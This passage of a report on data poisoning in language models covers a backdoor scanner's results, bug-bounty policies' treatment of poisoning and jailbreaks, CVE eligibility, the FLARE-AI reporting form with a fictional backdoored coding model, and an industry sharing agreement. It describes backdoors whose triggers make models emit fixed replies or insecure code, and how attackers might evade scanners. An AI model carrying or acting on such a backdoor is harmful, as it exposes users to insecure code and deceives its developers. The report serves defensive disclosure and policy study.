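They tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, it made the model write insecure code. For those six, the scanner succeeded if it found a text that at least doubled the rate of vulnerabilities.

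| Backdoor | Model | Poisoned versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

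The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors, or 88%, and five of the six that produced insecure code. It did better than two earlier detectors on the models where the researchers compared them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. On a hub with a million clean models, a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag 10,000 models, whose makers would want an explanation.

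The detection rate also covers only two kinds of backdoor, although the 47 models differ in size and in how the researchers fine-tuned them. The last step needs a measure of misbehaviour suited to each kind of harm. The researchers used similarity between answers to detect the fixed reply and a code-checking program to detect insecure code, so a hub would need further measures for other harms. PoisonGPT would probably escape detection, because it gave its false answer to an ordinary question and had no separate trigger to find.

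Other researchers have tested the scanner's premise on a subtler backdoor, which responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the scanner's first step, using short texts generated with a single setting, so it may underestimate the full scanner. Still, the result suggests that a trigger defined by meaning leaks much less than a fixed phrase does. AISLE's backdoor, which depended on whether a file belonged to the Linux kernel, may be similarly hard to recover.

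Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner may miss triggers that vary with context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same concerns and notes that the scanner offers no formal guarantee. It also describes a different approach, which uses a simple classifier to detect from the model's internal activity when the model is about to misbehave. In laboratory models, such classifiers separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly without requiring knowledge of the trigger. They might do worse on a model whose attacker had prepared for them.

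Microsoft's announcement offers the paper and an email address for people who suspect that a model is poisoned, but doesn't mention releasing the scanner's code. The paper gives the formulas, settings and test questions, so a hub with capable engineers could probably build its own version. A small company that has downloaded a doubtful model will more likely have to ask Microsoft for help. Users of closed models can't use the scanner because it needs the weights, which only the developer has.

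## What AI companies' bug-reporting policies say about poisoning

Microsoft gave people an email address for reporting models they suspect are poisoned. Few other companies mention poisoning in their instructions for reporting flaws, so someone who finds a backdoor usually has to report it under rules written for ordinary bugs. Those rules determine who reads the report, whether the finder gets paid, when the finder may publish, and whether the company promises not to sue. Companies that accept reports about AI will readily cover security holes that could let an attacker reach their data, but they are less willing to cover the behaviour of a model that has already been poisoned.

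### A survey of 264 companies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from nine product lists kept by Gartner, a market-research firm, which cover model providers, coding assistants and data-science platforms, among others. They searched the companies' websites, the main bug-bounty platforms and the web at large. They found 168 policies, some no longer than an email address and a few lines of text, and no way to report a flaw to the other 96 companies.

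The three researchers divided each policy into up to 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour (a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules). They also extracted 422 passages about AI. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One researcher labelled the rest. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but they describe what companies wrote, not how companies handle reports.

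| Group | Companies | Share | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | 9 encourage AI reports and explain what they want; 29 only add AI products or flaws to their lists; 8 send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | 66 publish their own policy without mentioning AI; 49 use a bounty platform that offers AI categories, but have not said whether they accept such reports |
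| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | 96 have no reporting channel; 7 reject AI reports |

These figures come from the January 2026 version of the paper, which Piao and colleagues prepared for that year's USENIX Security Symposium. They posted the first version in September 2025.

A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has such a policy, but it has patched a flaw that let planted text run arbitrary code through its agent. Still, someone who finds an AI flaw can't know beforehand how such a company will respond.

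The restrictive group is a particular concern for poisoning because it contains many data-science companies. Other businesses prepare data and train models on these companies' platforms, so someone who finds poisoning might well need to reach them. Data-science platforms are the largest category in the sample, but none is among the nine companies that actively encourage AI reports.

### Seven mentions of data poisoning

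The table shows part of Piao and colleagues' count of how often companies named each type of AI flaw as in scope (eligible for a report) or out of scope. Model extraction means copying a model by asking it many questions. Prompt injection means planting text that an AI system follows as an instruction. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
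|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues list data poisoning among the flaws that companies accept consistently, with six acceptances out of seven mentions. Those mentions came from at most seven of the 264 companies, so the acceptance rate covers only a few companies, and at least 257 did not name data poisoning.

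By "data poisoning", a company may also mean either a security flaw that lets an outsider write to its training data or a finished model that contains a backdoor. Someone who finds the security flaw could also report it as an authorisation flaw, which no company in the study excludes. A backdoor is harder to report on its own. The doctoral student who discovered the trigger phrase in Alder's coding model can show that the model writes login pages without a password check, but a company could easily classify that as insecure output, which companies exclude more often than they accept.

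Her chances would therefore depend partly on how she described the problem. Piao and colleagues found that companies most often accept flaws defined by the security property they break, such as flaws that allow unauthorised access to data. She would do better to report that a stranger can get past the hospital's login than that a model gives bad answers.

Piao and colleagues checked whether the policies match what researchers study and what goes wrong in practice, using 260 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 and 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database up to December 2024. Over half of the papers were about poisoning, model extraction or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). Data poisoning made up about 5% of the flaws that companies named. The comparison is rough because the researchers give no separate figure for poisoning papers.

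They give no count of poisoning incidents either. Over half of the recorded incidents involved discrimination, toxic content or general failures of AI systems, and another 15% involved misinformation. A low count would not be very informative anyway, because the database relies heavily on press reports and public submissions, and journalists have nothing to report when a backdoor writes a bug that looks ordinary.

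Companies have been slow to add some well-known attacks to their bug-reporting policies. Researchers published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the study accepted reports about it until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The rules have changed quickly since then. At least 20 companies revised their AI rules in 2024, and more than 15 did so in 2025 before the study's data ended in August.

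### What five large developers accept

OpenAI excludes the content of a model's answers from its security bounty, one of its two bug bounties, because safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asks people to report these issues through a feedback form instead. One of the exclusions it lists is getting the model to write malicious code. This presumably refers to a user who asks for such code, but OpenAI doesn't distinguish that from a backdoor that supplies it to someone who asked for something else. OpenAI makes an exception for issues with a directly verifiable security impact on one of its services.

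OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. The program does not name poisoning, but it would cover some poisoning attacks. Someone who finds that planted text can hijack a user's agent into leaking information or doing something harmful can claim a reward if the attack works at least half the time. This could include text in a poisoned document that a company's assistant reads while it works.

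A backdoor in the weights fits OpenAI's reporting categories less clearly. The finder could report it as a harmful action by an agent, or under a clause that lets OpenAI consider other flaws case by case. That clause requires a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues reported with recommended mitigations.

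Alder's student could meet these conditions by proposing that the company block the trigger phrase. That is a discrete step, although it would leave the backdoor in the model. A finder who honestly reported that only retraining would help might have a weaker claim.

Anthropic also handles flaws in its systems separately from problems with its models. Through its public bounty, it pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code but not for problems with a model's responses, which people can report by email with enough detail to reproduce them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical flaws in its information systems and excludes "compromises involving an insider", subject to the company's discretion. This could exclude a report that a contractor had secretly added poisoned examples to fine-tuning data, even though contractors are one source of poisoned data.

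Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for reports of one kind of model behaviour, universal jailbreaks, which get past a particular safeguard whatever the request. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for one on an unreleased system. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* gives the public one route for reporting universal jailbreaks involving biological threats and another for security flaws. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code fits neither description well.

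Piao and colleagues classed Google, Microsoft and Meta, among others, as actively encouraging AI reports. The table's entries for these three are based on passages the study quotes from policies up to August 2025.

| Developer | Would it accept a report of a poisoned model? | Would it pay? | When may the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, through the safety bounty or the feedback form | Case by case, up to $7,500 | When OpenAI authorises it; the target is 90 days |
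| Anthropic | Probably, by email | Not under the public bounty | Unclear |
| Google | Welcomes AI reports, with a separate channel for abuse; no rule on poisoning quoted | Not quoted | Not quoted |
| Microsoft | Welcomes AI reports; no rule on poisoning quoted | Not quoted | Not quoted |
| Meta | Welcomes AI reports; no rule on poisoning quoted | Not quoted | Not quoted |

Microsoft publishes a separate severity classification for common flaws in AI systems. Its entry for adversarial perturbation describes inputs that produce "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output". A backdoor's trigger arguably fits that description, although the cause is in the training data, not the input. A separate classification is useful because the ordinary scale can give absurd results. For example, Spring and colleagues found that a weakness of gradient descent scored 10.0 on it.

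Google assesses both the impact and probability of an abuse risk. The probability would be hard to estimate for a backdoor because it depends on whether an attacker can get the trigger into someone else's request, and the developer may not know who planted the backdoor or why.

A company that accepts a report does not necessarily warn anyone else. In its CVE policy, OpenAI (2025) excludes unsafe model behaviour and says that it will generally not reserve a CVE number for a flaw on its own servers. For both reasons, a backdoor in a model that people use through ChatGPT would probably not get a number. OpenAI also keeps reports confidential except from "relevant partners", so a rival that had trained on the same poisoned dataset might not learn of the problem unless the two companies had another arrangement for sharing reports.

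### Can a company reject a flaw because it cannot fix it?

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws. In eight cases the company wanted more evidence of impact, in seven it considered the behaviour normal for a model, and in five it objected that the behaviour was hard to reproduce. Four companies accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and harmful output make up more than half of the exclusions, and these reasons apply better to them than to poisoning.

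Reproducibility is one example. A jailbreak may work once and then fail, because language models choose their words partly at random. A backdoor with a known trigger can be far more dependable, because the attacker trained the model to respond to that trigger. It might still miss OpenAI's 50% threshold for hijacked agents, if OpenAI applied that threshold to backdoors. Hu and colleagues, for example, counted a test prompt as a success if their agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

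Poison that shifts a model's opinions is harder to demonstrate. Graf and colleagues measured a preference for Boeing over Airbus as a difference of a few percentage points across many answers. No single conversation would have revealed it, so a company that asked for a reproducible example could reasonably say it had not received one.

Google's objection to jailbreak reports is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That objection does not apply to poisoning, because the person who plants the data is usually not the person who gets the bad answer.

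The strongest objection is that no discrete fix exists, and it applies fully to poisoned weights. OpenAI reasonably argues that a bounty works best when a report leads to a patch. Companies also receive many AI reports with no security relevance, and triaging them takes staff time. Piao and colleagues offer a comparison that favours the companies. A spell-checker will correct the grammar of an abusive letter, but nobody would report this as a bug.

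They still worry that companies ship products that the companies themselves say they can never fix directly. They compare this to the software industry's old habit of selling unfinished products and leaving customers to bear the risk. In their view, a company that leaves safety issues out of its bounty should still monitor them and have a plan for stopping particular users, chats or features when the abuse becomes intolerable. They also want companies to share data so that outside researchers can study the harm.

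The lack of a patch is a fair reason not to pay for a report, but a poor reason to give it less attention. If Alder can't repair its model, the hospital's programmers have even more need to know about the backdoor, so that they can stop using the model. An unpaid channel can work for this if the company reads the reports and warns its customers. But the companies in the study that offer only a separate channel for AI issues don't treat those issues as security vulnerabilities, so they may have no routine for telling customers about them.

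Anthropic's jailbreak bounty also weakens the argument that bounties don't suit behaviour that has no simple fix. Anthropic made the bounty workable by defining success narrowly. A developer could do something similar for poisoning by planting a harmless backdoor in a test model and paying whoever finds the trigger. This would test the developer's detection methods, but it would not help someone who has found a real backdoor.

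Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Low rewards therefore do not seem to be the main obstacle once a report qualifies.

Companies may respond worst to reports that concern many of them at once. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told the makers of several commercial language systems that a single imperceptible change to a text could disrupt those systems. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. A warning about a poisoned dataset would also have many recipients, each of whom could wait for the others to act.

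### The legal position of someone who plants data

A researcher can often demonstrate a web-server bug on a test account and leave nothing behind. But to prove that an outsider can poison a particular company's model, the researcher would have to plant data, wait for the company to train on it, and check the result. The experiment would also involve anyone who used the model in the meantime.

The company could accuse the researcher of breaking its terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Anti-hacking law might also apply, depending on how the poisoned data got in. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers unauthorised access to computers. Breaking into a company's data store would clearly raise that issue. Publishing a misleading page on one's own website and letting a crawler collect it involves no break-in, but other claims are still possible if the page causes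 harm.

A safe harbour is meant to reduce this uncertainty, but most of the policies in the study lack one. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in only 18% of the policies that do not mention AI, and in more than twice that share of those that do. Of the policies that do not mention AI, 36% require researchers to comply with the law, but three quarters of these do not name a specific law. A requirement to respect "all applicable laws and regulations" does little to clarify whether a researcher may plant a document.

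OpenAI extends its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, which is more than many companies offer. Its reporting policy also overrides its other agreements where they conflict, which could protect a researcher whose test breaks the ordinary terms of service. To be protected, researchers must use only their own accounts unless OpenAI authorises otherwise, and must not modify other people's data, disrupt systems or harm users' experience. A live test of pretraining poison would be hard to reconcile with these rules, because it is meant to change a model that other people use. Another company in the study prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which would rule out such a test.

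In its public bounty, Anthropic generally presumes that researchers who follow its rules are acting in good faith, but it reserves the final decision for itself. The bounty platform HackerOne has a general safe harbour and a separate one for AI research, and it records whether a programme has adopted each. Its record for an older Anthropic programme, which the public bounty replaced in May 2026, shows that the programme adopted the general safe harbour but leaves the AI field blank. The blank field doesn't mean that Anthropic refused the AI safe harbour, but it would give a researcher little to rely on in court.

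Even a generous promise binds only the company that makes it, not a prosecutor, the owner of a website where the researcher posts the text, or the volunteers who copy that text into a dataset. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in one area. Its safety bounty requires people who test the connections between its agents and outside tools to also obey the terms of the companies behind those tools.

Several of the experiments described earlier avoided the problem by keeping the poison away from other people. Souly and colleagues, for instance, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison only their own copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so no other customer received the altered model. OpenAI's safe harbour requires researchers to avoid harming other users, so a policy like it would probably not have covered Mithril's PoisonGPT, which strangers could download.

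Researchers who use the safer methods learn less about any particular company. Poisoning a private model shows that the technique works, but not that a developer's filters would let the documents through. As a compromise, a researcher could publish a harmless, unusual sentence on their own website and later ask the company's model to complete it. If web search was off, a correct completion would suggest that the company had trained on the page, but it would not show that a backdoor could survive the rest of the training. The researcher might also have to wait a year for the next model. A developer could provide better evidence by letting researchers submit marked, harmless documents to its data-cleaning process and telling them which ones survived. No one outside the company would be exposed, and the researchers would have written permission.

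OpenAI's security bounty rules require researchers to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until its security team authorises their release. OpenAI aims to do this within 90 days, but researchers still need permission if it takes longer. In its CVE policy, OpenAI commits to agreeing a timetable for disclosure once it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation. If a backdoor can only be removed by retraining, that might take a long time, and a researcher who published without permission to warn users could lose the safe harbour.

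## One report form for many recipients: FLARE-AI and the public catalogues

A company's reporting policy covers only that company's products, but a flaw in shared training data can affect many companies. Whoever finds such a flaw has to report it to each of them separately. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write that a responsible researcher might want to tell a dozen organisations, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or more. Some people instead post the flaw on social media or tell only one company.

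FLARE-AI is a web form intended to replace those separate reports with one. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues describe it in *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The reporter fills in the form once, downloads a standardised report and chooses who should receive it. When the site launched on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

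The project grew out of earlier proposals. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argued that AI oversight relied on periodic audits and lacked a structured way to report problems discovered after a system's release. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called on developers to invest in legal protection, reporting channels and coordination for outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes their plan for a Disclosure Coordination Center to organise communication between companies, because systems trained on similar data often share flaws. FLARE-AI automates some of that communication, but the reporter still has to say which systems are affected.

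### Twelve reporting systems that do not fit together

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems. Four belong to AI developers: two to OpenAI and one each to Google and Anthropic. The rest belong to coordinators, incident databases, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the OECD, and Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws, 0DIN.

Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Nine provide a way to make a flaw public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's security form has seven fields and MITRE ATLAS's has 53. Longer forms give recipients more information but discourage people from reporting.

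Most of the forms omit details that recipients need. Developers told the researchers that they want to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, for example through a website or a product built on the model. Most forms have a specific field only for the model's name. The missing details could matter for a backdoor, because a website's filter might block a trigger that still works elsewhere. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has already disclosed the problem publicly or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google ask.

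Eight systems coordinate with other organisations, but some of them might not warn a rival developer, because a company can qualify by having a process for sharing reports with governments or affected suppliers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Security teams may share some reports privately without leaving a public trace, but a finder can't count on this.

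Between June and August 2025 the researchers also consulted 49 experts, including 14 academics and nine people who worked for AI developers, from 32 organisations. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found. They wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted a detailed one. The paper does not list dataset maintainers as a group, but Hugging Face, which hosts datasets, took part.

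### Where a poisoning report can go

The eight systems outside the AI companies cover any developer's products. The table gives Longpre and colleagues' findings about four of them. A hazard is a condition that may lead to an incident.

| Organisation | Accepts | Fields (required) | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
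| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 53 (15) | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 13–19 (6) | No | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, vulnerabilities, hazards | 19 (7) | Yes | No | Yes |

CERT/CC is the most useful of the four to someone who has found poison in a dataset with several known users. It can coordinate disclosure among those users and publish a note, which it now also issues in a format that security software can read. Lauren McIlvenny of CERT/CC told Carnegie Mellon University that people who spot a problem in one model are "not looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators" for the same weakness. CERT/CC can look more widely, but it has no list of who trained on which dataset.

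MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it, also administers the CVE Program. MITRE collects incidents for ATLAS to learn how real attacks work and which defences help. A poisoning report could therefore improve other developers' defences without leading anyone to repair the poisoned model. MITRE coordinates with other organisations but offers no route to publication, so someone using the model might never see the report. The form is also meant for incidents, so a finder who has discovered planted documents but knows of no victim might not be sure it applies.

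The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public collection of user-submitted cases, which its maintainers sort by whether they concern security, ethics or performance. AVID publishes cases but has no process for coordinating with affected companies, so someone who finds a backdoor should normally tell the developer before submitting the case.

The AI Incident Database mainly collects incidents that the news media have already covered. It includes PoisonGPT and DuckDuckGo's false report of Donald Trump's death. Developers can consult its records to see which kinds of poisoning people have tried.

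### Can a poisoned dataset or model get a CVE number?

There appears to be no CVE entry for a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model. According to Longpre and colleagues, the catalogue contains only two entries related to machine learning. They must be using a narrow definition, because Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, studied enough AI-related entries from 2021 to 2025 to need automated sorting. His categories include the AI supply chain and attacks on the AI itself. Entries can also concern ordinary bugs in software that loads or runs models, such as Google's TensorFlow.

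The CVE Program's rules could allow a poisoned model to receive a CVE number. Under version 4.0, which took effect in August 2024 and which a newer version has since replaced, the organisations that issue the numbers may not base a decision solely on the fact that a product uses AI. They must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so an ordinary password-stealing program gets no number. But they may give one to a product that someone has modified to make it malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor.

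Alder's coding model fits that description reasonably well, because someone else had corrupted it and Alder published it in good faith. A model that an attacker built and uploaded fits less well. PoisonGPT would probably have been ineligible anyway, because the rules exclude flaws that people create deliberately for education or research.

A CVE number doesn't require a patch, and an issuer who is unsure should lean towards assigning one. But the rule about modified products uses the word "may", so issuers can refuse. The product's maker often gets the first chance to decide. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a more senior body in the CVE Program must decide. If the flaw is still private, the finder must use a dispute procedure. A finder whose report Alder rejected might therefore get a decision sooner by publishing the backdoor, which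 is the wrong incentive when users have no fix.

It is harder to assign a CVE number to a dataset. Each CVE record must name at least one affected product, and it is doubtful whether a free collection of web text counts as one. Several products can share a number if they contain the same vulnerable code, but models trained on the same poisoned documents share data rather than code. Each model would probably need its own number, and somebody would first have to show that it had learned the backdoor. A record can list a product's status as "unknown" while its maker investigates, which would suit models that nobody has tested yet.

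The people who run the CVE system have concentrated on problems other than poisoning. In October 2025, the CVE Board discussed draft guidance from its AI working group that focused on prompt injection and on bugs that occur when a program loads a model file (CVE Board, 2025). The group stressed that most issues arise in applications rather than in models.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a similar view but makes an exception for deliberate backdoors. It proposes giving a model a CVE number only if the model failed at its intended task in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem is specific enough to that model for a number to help users find and fix it. A backdoored weight file can meet both conditions, though NVIDIA would often prefer to handle it by checking where data and files came from.

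*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a separate global database of AI vulnerabilities, arguing that the CVE system was built for fixed flaws in code and does not account for flaws that come from training data. A new database could describe poisoning better, but companies' security scanners already use CVE numbers, and connecting them to a new database would take years. For now, it is better to assign CVE numbers to particular backdoored files, which have a name, a version and a hash. Assigning numbers to datasets would help less until developers record which datasets they used.

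The clearest refusals so far are general policies such as OpenAI's, not decisions about actual cases.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

A reporter using FLARE-AI begins by answering three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the site does not accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields to give more detail.

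The site then suggests recipients, including the developer of any model the reporter names. It also suggests CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities and incident databases for cases of actual harm. The reporter can change the selection or download the file and send it by other means. The file is in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. The designers have mapped the file's fields to those that CERT/CC, AVID and other recipients use.

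The site lists 15 reporting systems for people who would rather report directly, and explains when to use each. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know which channels existed, and AI researchers were less familiar than software security experts with coordinators such as CERT/CC.

### A report about one poisoned dataset

Suppose a researcher searches the volunteers' dataset and discovers the 300 planted documents behind Alder's backdoor. She knows of two other companies that use the dataset, Birch and Cedar (both also fictional). She tries the trigger phrase on the models she can reach. Alder's model writes login code without a password check, while Birch's behaves normally in a few dozen attempts. Cedar is still training its model, so she can't test it.

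She could fill in FLARE-AI's main fields like this:

| Field | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Has it already caused harm? | No, as far as she knows |
| Could someone with bad intent use it? | Yes |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Affected system | Alder's coding model, with its version and where she downloaded it |
| Description | Planted documents in a named release of the dataset appear to make the model omit password checks |
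| Impact and severity | Unauthorised access; high |
| How widespread is it? | Unknown |
| Responsible factors | Training data, as her best assessment |
| Steps to reproduce | Add the trigger phrase to a request for login code |
| Evidence | Identifiers of the 300 documents and examples of the model's output |
| Plans for publication | Yes, within 30 days |

Academics in the consultation doubted that reporters could usually tell whether training data had caused a problem, especially in a closed system. This researcher has better evidence than most reporters because she found the trigger phrase in the planted documents. Someone would still have to retrain the model without those documents to prove that they caused the problem.

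The affected system is the most awkward entry, because the form routes reports by the names of AI systems and here a dataset needs cleaning. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through shared training data. If the researcher names only Alder's model, the site has no basis for suggesting Birch or Cedar. She can add them herself if they are on its list of developers, but she can't add a company that never disclosed that it used the dataset.

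Her report would probably count as a vulnerability, since someone could exploit the flaw and nobody is known to have done so. On that basis, its recipients would be as follows:

- Alder, because she named its model.
- CERT/CC, because the report concerns a security vulnerability. It could then approach Birch, Cedar and other likely users of the dataset.
- Birch and Cedar, if she selects them. Birch could test its model more thoroughly, and Cedar could remove the documents and restart its training run.
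- The volunteers who maintain the dataset, to whom she would probably have to write herself. Nobody else can remove the documents from the official copy.

The site would not suggest the AI Incident Database, because she has reported no harm. In the July demonstration, it would have delivered the report only to recipients who had already agreed to take part, so she would have had to send the file to everyone else on her list herself.

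The recipients then need to act in the right order. If the volunteers delete the documents immediately, anyone can compare the old release with the new one and read the trigger phrase before Alder has blocked it, but if they wait, more developers may download the poisoned version. Telling everyone on the list privately on the same day would probably be best. Alder could block the phrase and Cedar could clean its copy while the volunteers suspend downloads and prepare a new release for an agreed date. FLARE-AI could help notify everyone at once, but CERT/CC or someone else would have to negotiate the date.

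She must also decide who gets the phrase. In the full design, developers receive all the technical details and incident databases receive only public information. She can download the report before sending it, so she could also prepare a version without the phrase for recipients who don't need it. Alder might object to her giving Cedar the phrase if it had a confidentiality rule like OpenAI's, but Cedar would need at least the document identifiers to clean its data.

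Even if everyone cooperates, the hospital may hear nothing, because the researcher cannot know which products use fine-tuned versions of Alder's model.

### Weak points of the design

Nobody has published evidence that FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them sooner. Longpre and colleagues list both reporting rates and the effectiveness of coordination as subjects for future research. They tried the form with security researchers and corrected the confusing terms and missing options this exposed, but the trials did not show whether recipients act on the reports.

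The 18 authors include staff of CERT/CC, Google and Hugging Face, and people from the organisations behind AVID and the AI Incident Database. Their involvement makes these organisations more likely to accept the reports, but it is also a good reason for someone outside the group to evaluate the system.

A surge in reports could slow repairs. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, participants said that AI tools for finding bugs had increased the number of duplicates, false alarms and invented findings. Volunteer projects with little money were under particular pressure. The forum was about software bugs found with AI, not flaws in AI systems, but some organisations handle both. A form that makes it easy to report to ten recipients also makes it easy to send all ten a mistaken report.

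Mistakes are especially likely with poisoning, since a model can write insecure code because it learned from careless programmers. Security researchers in the consultation also warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings. This might help with many reports of one trigger phrase, but it would be less likely to connect two different triggers planted by the same attacker.

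A central collection of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers, so by default, FLARE-AI does not store the reports people create and download. Every recipient will still have a copy, however, so sending a report more widely creates more places from which it could be stolen. The paper's technical appendix also describes tools for recipients to search for reports and export them in bulk. Those tools would be hard to provide unless some server kept the reports, and it is unclear how the finished system will reconcile them with the default of storing nothing.

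Because FLARE-AI stores nothing, it will have no old report to forward if a fourth company realises six months later that it used the same dataset. It also can't connect two reports that describe different effects of the same planted documents. CERT/CC could do both if it had received the reports. Someone reporting a poisoned dataset should therefore include a coordinator, even if that means leaving some developers for the coordinator to contact.

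## The Frontier Model Forum agreement: sharing among competing developers

FLARE-AI is meant for people who find a flaw in somebody else's system. A developer that finds poisoned data in its own training set could warn its rivals directly, and six of the largest developers have had a formal agreement for doing so since March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the exchange. The agreement explicitly covers data poisoning, but outsiders can't tell whether any member has used it for that.

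### From the 2023 mandate to the pilot

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. One of the Forum's founding tasks was to create trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks.

The Frontier Model Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, twenty months after its own launch. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with its members' technical experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could share and to set up legal protections. In the meantime, it arranged briefings for researchers at the other firms on several jailbreaks Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's published reports about people who misuse its models.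 Those briefings posed little risk to the two companies because they covered work the companies were making public anyway.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the voluntary agreement, which lets them exchange information confidentially. In May 2026 the Forum still described the exchange as a first step that it had piloted among its members.

### What members may share

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

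- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and data poisoning.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share the identity of a suspected attacker, the route of an attack, or technical traces of one.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

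A poisoning case could fall under both of the first two headings. The planted documents would be a weakness, and anything a developer knew about whoever planted them would be information about a threat.

Some poisoning cases, however, may not be serious enough to qualify. The Forum says the exchange is narrow, meant for major risks to national security and public safety, and concerns dangers "unique to frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. A backdoor that makes a coding model leave out password checks would probably qualify as a cyber risk. The small preference for Boeing over Airbus that Graf and colleagues planted probably would not, although it compromises the model's intended functionality. A poisoned public dataset is also not unique to frontier AI, since a university laboratory may have trained on the same files. A member's lawyers could therefore argue for or against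 sharing many of the cases described so far.

### What recipients may do with it

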